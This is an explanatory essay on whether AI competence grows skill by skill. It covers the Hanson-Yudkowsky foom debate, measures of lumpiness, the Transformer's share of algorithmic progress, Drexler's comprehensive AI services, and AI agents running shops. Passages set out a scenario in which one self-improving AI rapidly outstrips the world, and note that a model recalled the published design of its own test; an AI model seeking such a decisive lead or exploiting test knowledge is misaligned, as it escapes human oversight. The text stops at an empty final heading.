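# The view that generality and agency in AI accumulate skill by skill

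## What it means for competence to be piecemeal

According to the piecemeal view, an AI system gains abilities, tools and pieces of knowledge one at a time, and after enough of these gains people start to describe it as generally capable. Its broad competence has no single source. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler have each defended a version of this view. Their opponents expect competence to become general when some core comes together, over a fairly short stretch of progress. The disagreement affects forecasts of how much warning people would have before very capable AI arrives, and whether one company or government could pull far ahead of its rivals.

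### One job, many skills

Suppose an AI agent (a model that can use software tools as well as write text) has to run a small online shop. It must work out what people want, find suppliers and bargain with them, set prices above cost, reorder before stock runs out, handle late deliveries and refunds, and turn away fraudsters. It must also remember decisions it made months earlier. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives much the same list in describing a test where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Would an AI acquire these skills one at a time, or most of them together?

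In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a real self-service store in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it priced goods badly, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced an end to discount codes, then went back to offering them within days.

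By December the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) lists what had been added: a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser, and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent was still gullible, and was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member stepped in. Most of the additions fixed a specific fault, which suggests that competence grew in pieces. But Anthropic had also switched to newer models and kept changing the setup, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from a better model.

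Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, later opened a store in San Francisco with an AI manager named Luna. By April 2026, Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and made about $2,000 in sales, according to *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026). Rent was around $7,500 a month. Axel Backlund, one of the company's founders, said that Luna could do all of its tasks individually but might lack "a strategic element".

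There are two ways to read that remark. Strategy may be one more separate skill, which Luna lacks just as the office shopkeeper lacked skill at pricing. Or it may be what makes an AI's separate abilities work together, in which case an AI that gained it would improve at many jobs besides shopkeeping. Much of the disagreement over piecemeal competence is about which reading is right. Results from online businesses do not settle the question yet. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and run them for real profit. Eight of the businesses on its page had between zero and four sales each, and had lost between $18 and $503.

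### The vocabulary

A skill is the ability to do one kind of task to a given standard, and the standard matters. The office shopkeeper, for example, could set a price from its first day but could not reliably set one that made a profit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or quickly learn to do.

Agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, choosing and correcting actions as needed. A system can have plenty of skill and little agency. A good translation program, unlike a shopkeeper, has no goal to pursue from week to week. Agency also draws on abilities that seem basic, such as memory. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI manager, dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the policy it had written itself.

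Jaggedness is unevenness in a system's skills, with some far above human level and others below. Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent secured permits for outdoor seating, set up the electricity and placed job advertisements, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. A newer model can also be worse at a job than its predecessor. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5.5 finished the year with $9,235 on average, against $11,182 for the older Claude Opus 5, as the company reported in 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the same test. It recalled the published paper about the test, including how the simulation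 models demand for each product, but it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

The remaining terms concern progress over time. Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. The term is Hanson's, and the wiki entry *Lumpiness* collects some of its uses. In one, innovations are lumpy when "gain relative to effort varies over a wide range", so a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which could last weeks or decades.

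A discontinuity is a jump in some measure well above its past trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures such jumps by the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the old rate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person.) If chess programs had been gaining 40 rating points a year and a new program suddenly added 400, that would be a discontinuity of ten years. The group's real example is a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings, equivalent to a bit over five years of earlier progress.

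This definition applies only to a measure that already has a trend, so the first scooter of a new brand does not count as a discontinuity, even though the number of such scooters went from zero to one. A discontinuity is also always relative to a particular measure. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but AI Impacts finds no obvious jump in the cost of that power. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) identifies ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one interesting measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases.

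### Three claims that people run together

People who say that AI progress is piecemeal often mean that competence has no unifying mechanism, that it grows without jumps, and that it grows slowly. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Whether an AI's abilities share one mechanism is a separate question from whether its performance jumps. A shop agent with dozens of unrelated skills might sell two items a week while customers can pay only by posting a cheque, then two hundred the week after someone adds card payments. Sales would jump, but card payment isn't the mechanism behind the agent's skill at finding suppliers. A single mechanism could also bring progress without a jump. AI Impacts considers the possibility that intelligence rests on one fairly simple algorithm and that current deep learning, the training of large neural networks, already is that algorithm. The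 remaining work would then be mostly gathering enough computing hardware, which people would ordinarily expect to bring steady progress.

How AI gains skills also doesn't determine how fast it gains them. If running a shop took 500 separate skills and developers added ten a week, an agent would have them all in under a year. The change would be very fast even though nothing unified the skills. Developers might keep up such a pace by working in many teams at once, or by using AI to build AI. A single algorithm for general competence, on the other hand, could take decades to become usable. If somebody found one tomorrow but it needed a million times more computing power than anyone could afford, and affordable computing power doubled every two years, the wait would be about 40 years.

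People confuse jumps with speed more than any other pair of ideas here. A measure that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, but it has no discontinuity as long as it stays on that trend. If a measure that improves by 1% a year jumps by ten years' worth of progress at once, AI Impacts would count that as a sizeable discontinuity, even though the gain is only about 10% and most people would never notice it.

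The debate about takeoff has also confused continuous progress with slow progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* observes that writers have moved from asking whether progress will be fast or slow to asking whether it will be continuous. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI that can produce, say, 50% growth in world output to arrive before AI that can produce 100%. Christiano thinks the gap between the two will probably be years, but the essay adds that progress can be continuous without such a long gap. AI could pass through every intermediate stage and still leave governments very little time to react.

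Strictly, the piecemeal view is only a claim about what competence consists of. Many of its defenders also expect smooth or slow progress, and they may be right, but they need further arguments for that. So neither a year of startling AI progress nor a smooth progress curve is in itself evidence for or against the view.

### Secret sauce and missing gear

Competence could arrive suddenly in at least two ways, which have different implications for the piecemeal view. One is a secret sauce, a single insight or mechanism that would by itself make a system broadly competent. If one exists, finding it would be a very large discovery.

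The other is a missing gear. The last part to arrive may be quite small, and it matters only because the other parts are already in place and cannot do much without it. The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* illustrates a broader version of the idea with an AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but helpful at 35, when it can automate some particular part of the work. The first project to get there could then outgrow the others without a great breakthrough. The entry also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. Yudkowsky's example is feral children, who have human brains but whose abilities suffer badly because they grow up without human culture.

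*Lumpiness* distinguishes two ways that AI progress could consist of many small insights. Each insight might make an AI slightly better, which seems to be what Hanson has in mind. Or the insights might do almost nothing for a long time, until one of them completes a working set. Neither case requires a big idea, but AI improves smoothly only in the first. So showing that AI research has no big idea to find doesn't show that AI won't improve suddenly.

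AI Impacts gives a general reason to doubt that there is a missing gear. Suppose that guns were a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would end up with a much better and much more expensive gun. Bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Similarly, any real owner of the shop that took only cheques would have noticed the problem in the first week and fixed it. This reasoning works when people can see which part is missing, and *Missing gear for intelligence* includes a note asking whether AI Impacts is assuming that they can. The question seems fair, because nobody can invest in a gear that nobody knows is missing, and general intelligence is so poorly understood that this may be the case.

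Writers also do not always make clear which kind of jump they expect. *Missing gear for intelligence* finds Yudkowsky's writings ambiguous, with some passages pointing to deep insights still to come and others to a small final piece. Yudkowsky has also remarked that evolution cannot have worked with a missing gear in the literal sense, by building a machine around a gear and then leaving it out. Engineers can do this because a program can stay half-finished for years, but every ancestor of a human being had to be a working animal.

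People who hold the piecemeal view deny that there is an integration threshold, a point at which existing parts begin to work together and competence becomes general over a short stretch of progress. Either a secret sauce or a missing gear could bring a system to such a threshold, and the way to tell whether it has crossed one is to see how much improves afterwards. Suppose that Andon Labs found Luna's missing strategic element and the store began to turn a profit. If nothing else changed, the element would be a missing gear for shopkeeping, which someone like Hanson could accept. If it also let AI agents run cafés, manage laboratories and plan election campaigns, with no separate work on each, then Luna would have crossed an integration threshold. People who expect such a threshold argue largely from the gap between humans and other apes, which they think is too wide for a long series of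 separate gains to explain.

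## Hanson's case that intelligence is many small tools

Robin Hanson thinks AI will not cross such a threshold. He describes a mind as a very large collection of tools, most of which help with only some tasks, and he thinks people improve such collections a little at a time. He worked out much of the argument on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself could far surpass everyone else within weeks or even hours, which he called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of a second, live debate in 2011, and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

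Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have enormous effects. They disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. According to Sotala, Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 10%.

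### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people make better tools, sometimes in a loop where tool A helps engineers improve B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. UberTool says it has found a set of tools with unusually strong links of this kind. It plans to keep its improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and stop only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

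The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought no team was better placed to carry out the UberTool plan. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, he wrote, which "usually accumulate from a large community of tool builders and users".

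Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If tool B accounts for 5% of A's performance, a 50% improvement in B makes A only 2.5% better. If B accounts for half, the same improvement makes A 25% better, which may be enough to find the next improvement. Copying and pasting is a small part of writing, and most of the work happens in the brain, which Engelbart could not redesign. An AI that rewrote its own mind would improve nearly everything it worked with.

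This arithmetic doesn't produce an explosion by itself. If each gain were half the previous one, a 25% gain would lead to one of 12.5%, then about 6%, and the process would fade out. Yudkowsky's argument also requires a better mind to be disproportionately better at finding improvements. Hanson responded that the economy already has many loops in which one kind of growth feeds another, and that these loops haven't made growth accelerate.

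One team that ran out of money is weak evidence about what any team could do, but the story does show how Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree. Hanson thinks no single insight could have replaced the thousands of small ones Engelbart lacked, while Yudkowsky thinks a single insight may be able to replace many small ones in building a mind.

### Intelligence and "betterness"

In his June 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion", Hanson imagined somebody discovering a grand theory of betterness. This person uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, then uses those advantages to improve the theory, and before long can make everything better at once. Nobody worries about this happening. "Better" mostly describes how well something suits what people want, and a better bridge and a better joke share nothing that an engineer could study. Hanson suspects that "intelligent" is a similar word,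 which sums up how well someone does across a huge range of mental tasks, and that there may be no single thing behind it to discover.

A reader of the post pointed out that much of being better at things is inductive inference, or drawing general conclusions from limited evidence. Mathematicians have a powerful theory of inductive inference, although engineers can't learn from it what to build. The reader's point seems right, and it is a real difference between intelligence and betterness. It means a mind might contain at least one very general tool, but it doesn't show how much of the mind's performance comes from that tool.

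In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson accepted that general tools exist but argued that they account for a small share of the total. Most of what people learn at school or at work is useful only for particular things, and so is most of what gives one firm an advantage over another. Suppose that a mind has a thousand tools and that the most important one provides 2% of its performance. Doubling the value of that tool would be a major discovery, but it would make the mind only 2% better.

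The example works only if the tools' separate contributions add together. A better way of learning might improve all thousand tools, and the gain would then be larger than learning's small share today suggests. People who expect a core of general competence usually have something like this in mind.

Hanson's *Irreducible Detail* also argues that most good theories apply only in certain contexts, and that all of them together still leave a lot that nobody can predict, which modellers attribute to "noise". Future theories will explain more, but Hanson doubts they will ever explain everything. If he is right, even a mind with excellent general principles would need a lot of specific knowledge about whatever it was dealing with.

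Long before this debate, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is made of many small parts. His example is a child building a tower of blocks. One simple process starts the tower, another adds blocks and a third determines when to stop. Adding a block takes further processes, which find a block, pick it up and put it down. None of these processes understands towers. Minsky thought that intelligence comes from a great variety of such parts and that no single principle explains it. His book is mainly about how a mind works, while Hanson is interested in how minds improve and who gets ahead when they do.

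### Content and architecture

Hanson distinguished a system's content (its many small, separable features) from its architecture (the few features that everything else depends on). He followed Douglas Lenat in thinking that content matters much more. Yudkowsky considered Lenat's program Eurisko perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI yet built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. In his next project, Cyc, he set out to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and ask questions on its own.

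Yudkowsky thought that Cyc was hopeless and nearly all of its knowledge was fake. He suggested testing an AI system by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what the system could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc, he thought, would have almost nothing left. Hanson replied that the test was bad, because you couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random symbol.

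Hanson also compared minds to cities. He thinks making a city work is mostly a matter of "getting lots of details right", and he expects the same of minds. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because people want to be near the other people there. Much of the city's layout dates from the time of horses, and nobody deeply understands why it works so well. In theory, a genius with a complete science of cities could build a far better New York on empty land and take over the world with the profits. Hanson called this the "city-ularity", and he thinks it won't happen because so much depends on the details.

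A weakness of the comparison is that AI developers can train a system, discard it and start again with a new design, while nobody can build New York twenty times and keep the best one. Starting from scratch is therefore less risky for developers than for a city planner.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a later version of Hanson's argument, which gives fifteen reasons in one paragraph. They include the claims that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to AI performance in 60 years of research, and that in brains, as in economies, this architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong statements, and Muehlhauser agreed. So it makes sense to look at the evidence directly, starting with how researchers can measure lumpiness.

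### Measuring lumpiness

Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. Hanson's example is a technology that is expected to take about two centuries to arrive. If it comes in one unpredictable lump, there is about a 0.5% chance that it comes next year, which might be enough to justify preparing now. If it needs thousands of small steps, that chance is practically zero, and people can wait to prepare until more of the steps are done.

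His general evidence comes from research on innovation, which he thinks shows that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He told AI Impacts that a graph of the performance of the best locomotives at each date since around 1800 isn't perfectly smooth, but even the biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement. One reason progress is this gradual is that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it is useful, and waiting for them spreads out its effect.

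For academic research, Hanson's most concrete measure is citations. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the papers in most fields fall along the same curve. The curve is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the counts form a bell shape. If the natural logarithms had a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top 1% of papers would get about 11% of all citations and the top 10% about 43%. That is unequal, but a few papers don't dominate. Hanson expected recent papers on machine learning to show the same pattern, and said that an unusually lumpy one would count against his view.

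I'd be wary of the measure for the reason that Hanson finds it impressive.

If citations look equally lumpy in every field, they may reflect the habits of academics more than the size of discoveries. Hanson himself raised a version of this problem, in which academics might give the year's best advance in any field a set share of attention, and the tenth best a smaller share, regardless of their size. Citations would then have the same distribution in every field, even if some fields progressed through a few large advances and others through many small ones. Hanson thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

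Citation counts also can't show what many small advances achieve together. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Each improvement added nothing to explosive power because no working device existed yet, but the finished bomb produced about 22 kilotons. The papers behind it might have had ordinary citation counts.

The historical record contains large jumps, including the ten century-sized ones that AI Impacts identified. Hanson can accept this, since he says only that large innovations are rare and provide a small share of the total value, and a count of jumps doesn't measure that share. There is some more direct evidence for software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 study by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms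 had contributed from 50% to about 100% as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over years. Grace advised treating the estimates as optimistic, because people notice and measure fast-moving fields.

Tasks can also be lumpy, in the sense that splitting one between several systems would waste a lot of effort. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), prompted by Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI will consist of many separate services, Hanson compares this with the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, but most scholars now think that firms stay smaller than that unless they have a particular reason to grow, such as work that needs very close coordination. Hanson expects something similar of AI. The analogy shows that large AI systems would need a particular reason too, but there may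 be one. If training one model on everything improves its performance at each separate task, that would be a strong reason to build large systems.

### How much the Transformer explains

Language models offer a good test of whether AI progress comes from many small innovations. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train them to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which innovations were responsible.

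They began with a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same standard. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, since multiplying the separate gains together would make the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as an older one, but the actual figure was 7.9. This is roughly what Hanson would expect, although a few changes accounted for most of the gain.

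The results changed when the researchers varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that most language models now use, with its predecessor, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can relate each word directly to others in the passage. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend, they estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at the amounts of computation typical of 2017.

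At 2023 levels, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early type of Transformer made training 352 times more efficient. The "Chinchilla" rule, a better way to divide computation between larger models and more training text, contributed a factor of 3.7, and the other innovations they included contributed a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains make training about 3,360 times more efficient, allowing for rounding. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. On that basis, the Transformer gets 72% of the credit, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together get 88%.

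These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the 2023 estimate uses about a million times more computation than the smallest runs in the fitted trend. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Finally, 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. If small innovations account for all of that shortfall, the Transformer's share drops to about 59%, still more than half.

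The study also measures only the efficiency of the first stage of training. It leaves out techniques for making models follow instructions and later work on reasoning, some of which may consist of many small steps. It includes no experiments on training data, which is the part of the process closest to what Hanson calls content.

Even so, the Transformer looks like the kind of evidence Hanson asked for. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that his view of intelligence could change if he saw big, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. For this part of AI, the claim that most of the value comes from many small innovations seems wrong.

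His conclusion about a small team taking over the world holds up better. The Transformer didn't deliver its full value at once, because its advantage grew as developers bought more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them, so even a sudden leap in algorithms brings limited progress until developers have built up the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues add that such an innovation may look unimpressive in small experiments, which makes it hard to recognise. The Transformer's inventors also published it, and their rivals adopted it. A large lump therefore need not give one team a decisive lead, and a small team without much hardware would struggle to exploit such a lump.

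### AlphaGo Zero and language models

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that appeared in the same year as the Transformer. An earlier version had studied human games of Go, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Within days it was better than the version that had beaten one of the world's top players. Yudkowsky emphasised that DeepMind had discarded everything people had learned about Go and had ended up with a stronger program. If a system's capability came mostly from detailed content, discarding the human content should have made the program weaker. The program had also improved extremely quickly without redesigning itself.

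Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't change your estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, and that one large gain in AI shouldn't change your view of AI progress much either. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He later told AI Impacts that the earlier AlphaGo did look like a lump, but no bigger than others in the past 70 years of computing. He also thought experienced researchers could list the assumptions that made Go easier than other problems. For instance, Go has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A program can also play millions of games, each with a clear winner, which isn't possible with a task like running a shop.

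Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. The question was reasonable, because a theory is hard to refute if any single jump can be explained as an ordinary outlier. Hanson pointed to the test of citations in machine learning. His remark about two gains in a row is a more useful standard, and by that standard the Transformer is a problem for his view.

Language models are harder for Hanson to dismiss than Go programs, because they are not confined to a game. In *Foom Update* (2022), he acknowledged that relatively simple designs, trained on very large datasets, had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, and that architecture seemed to have a substantial influence, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems. But he saw no sign of foom, because the models did essentially nothing to improve themselves and the best were not much better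 than the second and third best. His point about self-improvement is now out of date, since AI developers use their models for a good deal of their own programming and research.

Another possible defence of Hanson is that a simple training method can produce a complicated mind. Nobody wrote a language model's knowledge of chemistry or contract law into it by hand, but the finished model may depend on a huge number of separate facts and skills. In that case, Hanson was wrong about how people would build a broadly capable system but may still be right about what it contains. The success of language models can't settle this by itself, because the same training could produce a mass of detail or a general core.

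### Whose predictions did better?

Yudkowsky has claimed that events since the debate favoured him over Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines this claim, and its readers disputed the scoring. Whether events favoured him depends heavily on which predictions one counts.

Hanson's predictions about when and how AI would arrive have held up poorly. In 2008 he thought that digital copies of human brains would probably come before AI written by programmers, and in 2019 he still put AI at least a century away, which already looks far too long. He also thought that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would want to import the knowledge in Cyc. Instead, developers trained their models on ordinary text. Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cyc has held up much better.

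But Yudkowsky didn't foresee language models either. In the 2011 debate he expected the critical event to be a first working prototype that ran on an ordinary 2 GHz processor and experimented on its own mental processes. Broad competence came instead from huge models and datasets. That same year, Hanson said future AI would owe its abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architectures as minor additions. He was right about the resources, but he underestimated new architectures if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the Transformer.

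Hanson's expectation that AI projects would gain from pooling what their systems know is especially hard to score. Developers rarely combine language models. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested that this is because most models have trained on very similar text and already know the same things, so combining them would add little. If so, the lack of trade between models is weak evidence about whether knowledge matters, because their developers had already drawn on the same enormous store of it.

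## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, whose work prompted Hanson's 2019 essay on the size of AI systems, asked whether advanced AI has to be a mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world where AI can do everything that people can do, but no single system does everything. Many AI services share the work, and each delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and time.

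In his *Book Review* (2019) of the report, Scott Alexander imagines a future version of Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages and handles complicated puns better than any human translator, but is still a translation app. Drexler is willing to give such an app almost unlimited knowledge. Knowing more chemistry, history and psychology would improve its translations, but each job would still end with a translated text.

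Drexler calls the full set of such services "comprehensive AI services". In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop that January, he wrote that "comprehensive" plays the role in this name that "general" plays in "AGI". In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier career in nanotechnology. Ngo points out that Drexler came to promote nanotechnology as a very precise kind of manufacturing rather than as tiny machines that copy themselves. Drexler similarly pictures AI as an industry, where other people expected a single self-improving machine.

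### Learning and competence

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Drexler thinks that definitions like this confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what she can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve a hard problem that afternoon, and people would still call her intelligent.

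AI developers routinely separate learning from doing the work. They train a system, freeze it and release copies, which can then work without learning anything more. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, numerical rewards shape the program during training, but the finished program runs without them. Developers can also pool what many copies experience. If a thousand self-driving cars each cover 100 miles a day, their maker can use the 100,000 miles of daily experience to train one improved model and send it to every car, so no car has to learn for itself.

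A general way of learning wouldn't immediately produce general competence. Even a perfect learner would know nothing about contract law until somebody gave it the time and material to study it. Drexler argues that the system that does the learning can be separate from the one that does the work.

The separation is less clear than it was in 2019. A language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without any change to its weights. Ngo noted a similar difficulty at the time. A system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do would save its owners the cost of constant retraining, but it would look much more like an AGI than a service.

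### Services in place of minds

Drexler prefers to start with a behaviour that somebody wants and ask what could provide it, whereas engineers usually start with a system and ask how it will behave. Software companies already work Drexler's way. They specify what each part of a program must do and how other parts can call it, and they leave its internals to whoever builds it. One service can then use several narrower ones without its makers understanding how those work.

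The arrangement is general because it includes a service that develops new services. This service would have to interpret a request, ask for clarification, propose a design, build and test it, monitor it in use, and upgrade it as complaints come in. Drexler expects developers to automate these jobs separately. He describes the resulting general capacity as a pool of functions rather than a thing or an agent.

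Drexler expects AI to consist of many separate parts, mainly because he sees knowledge as divided into loosely connected blocks. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Four people can learn these subjects at the same time, because learning one hardly depends on the others, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Managing the plant takes a fifth kind of knowledge that overlaps only slightly with theirs. Drexler argues that a single sealed system doing all of this would need the same division of labour inside it, where nobody could inspect it.

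Drexler also cites a 2017 experiment in which researchers built a translation system from thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts started out alike but came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training. This is good evidence that specialisation is useful, but it is awkward for Drexler because the specialists emerged inside one system that its developers trained as a whole, and no engineer decided what each of them was for.

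### Matching a request to a service

A large collection of services needs some way to find the right one. Drexler suggests doing this by distance. Machine-learning systems often represent a sentence, a picture or a product as a vector, a list of tens to thousands of numbers, with similar things getting similar lists. Developers could train a system to place requests and services in the same space, so that a request lands close to the services that would handle it well. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a request *q* and a service *s*, it is

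cos(*q*, *s*) = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| |*s*|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a shop has three AI services, and each vector has only four numbers, for how much a job involves language, images, forecasting and sound. Translation is at (1, 0, 0, 0), photo recognition at (0, 1, 0, 0) and sales forecasting at (0, 0, 1, 0). A request to translate a Dutch supplier's email that includes expected delivery dates is at (0.96, 0, 0.28, 0). A request to translate a label in a photograph is at (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). A request to tell from a fridge's hum whether it is about to fail is at (0, 0, 0.28, 0.96). All the vectors have length 1, which makes the similarities easy to work out.

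| Request | Translation | Photo recognition | Sales forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an email | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Translate a photographed label | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Judge a fridge by its hum | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The email goes to the translation service. The label needs two services, one to read the photograph and one to translate the words. Nothing is close to the fridge request. (A real system would use far longer vectors. With 1,000 numbers, two random vectors usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.28 would then suggest a real connection. With four numbers it means very little.)

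Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of this space, with broader services as larger tiles. The fridge request falls in a gap between tiles, and he proposes two fallbacks. The first is metalearning, in which a system has learned how to train new models efficiently. It might collect recordings of healthy and failing fridges and train a small model on them, perhaps starting from an existing service that does something similar. If that fails, the request goes to AI research systems, which are slower and need more resources, and which search for new network designs, training methods and data. If either approach succeeds, the new service becomes another tile and can handle the next question about a noisy fridge straight away.

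Finding a close match is easy even in a huge collection. Drexler mentions a method that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. Deciding what to look up is much harder. If a shop owner asks for help to "make this shop profitable", no existing service closely matches the request, so something has to break it into hundreds of smaller requests, put them in a sensible order, and detect when one has gone wrong. Drexler gives this work to coordinating services, and a lot depends on how capable they have to be.

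### Agents as one product among many

Drexler accepts agents built for particular tasks, such as bargaining with suppliers or driving a car. He denies that anyone needs an agent that can do everything and keeps rewriting itself.

Drexler argues that AI research is made up of different jobs, such as chip design, benchmark writing and the search for better network designs, and that none of them requires universal competence. Specialised tools can therefore take them over one by one, and the resulting advances can speed up further AI research without any system that modifies itself. Anyone close to building a self-improving general agent would already have software that was very good at AI development. They could use that software to produce whatever services people wanted, and a general agent would then add little. Drexler concludes that general ability doesn't require a general agent, and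 that very capable services would probably come first.

The last step is partly a matter of definition. Drexler counts coordinating services and developing new ones as services themselves, so a truly comprehensive set of services could do anything useful that a general agent could. He accepts this, and says that anyone who disagrees has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible or coherent. The remaining question is how much such a set would cost to build and run compared with a general agent.

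Drexler may also have moved the general mechanism into the service that builds other services, rather than removed it. A service that could build a good service for any request would be about as powerful as anything Yudkowsky had in mind. It would support the piecemeal view if it consisted of many narrow tools that developers improved one at a time. But if one insight made it work, that insight would be a secret sauce, even if every service it produced was narrow. Drexler expects many narrow tools, mainly because human research and development works that way.

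### Forecast and advice

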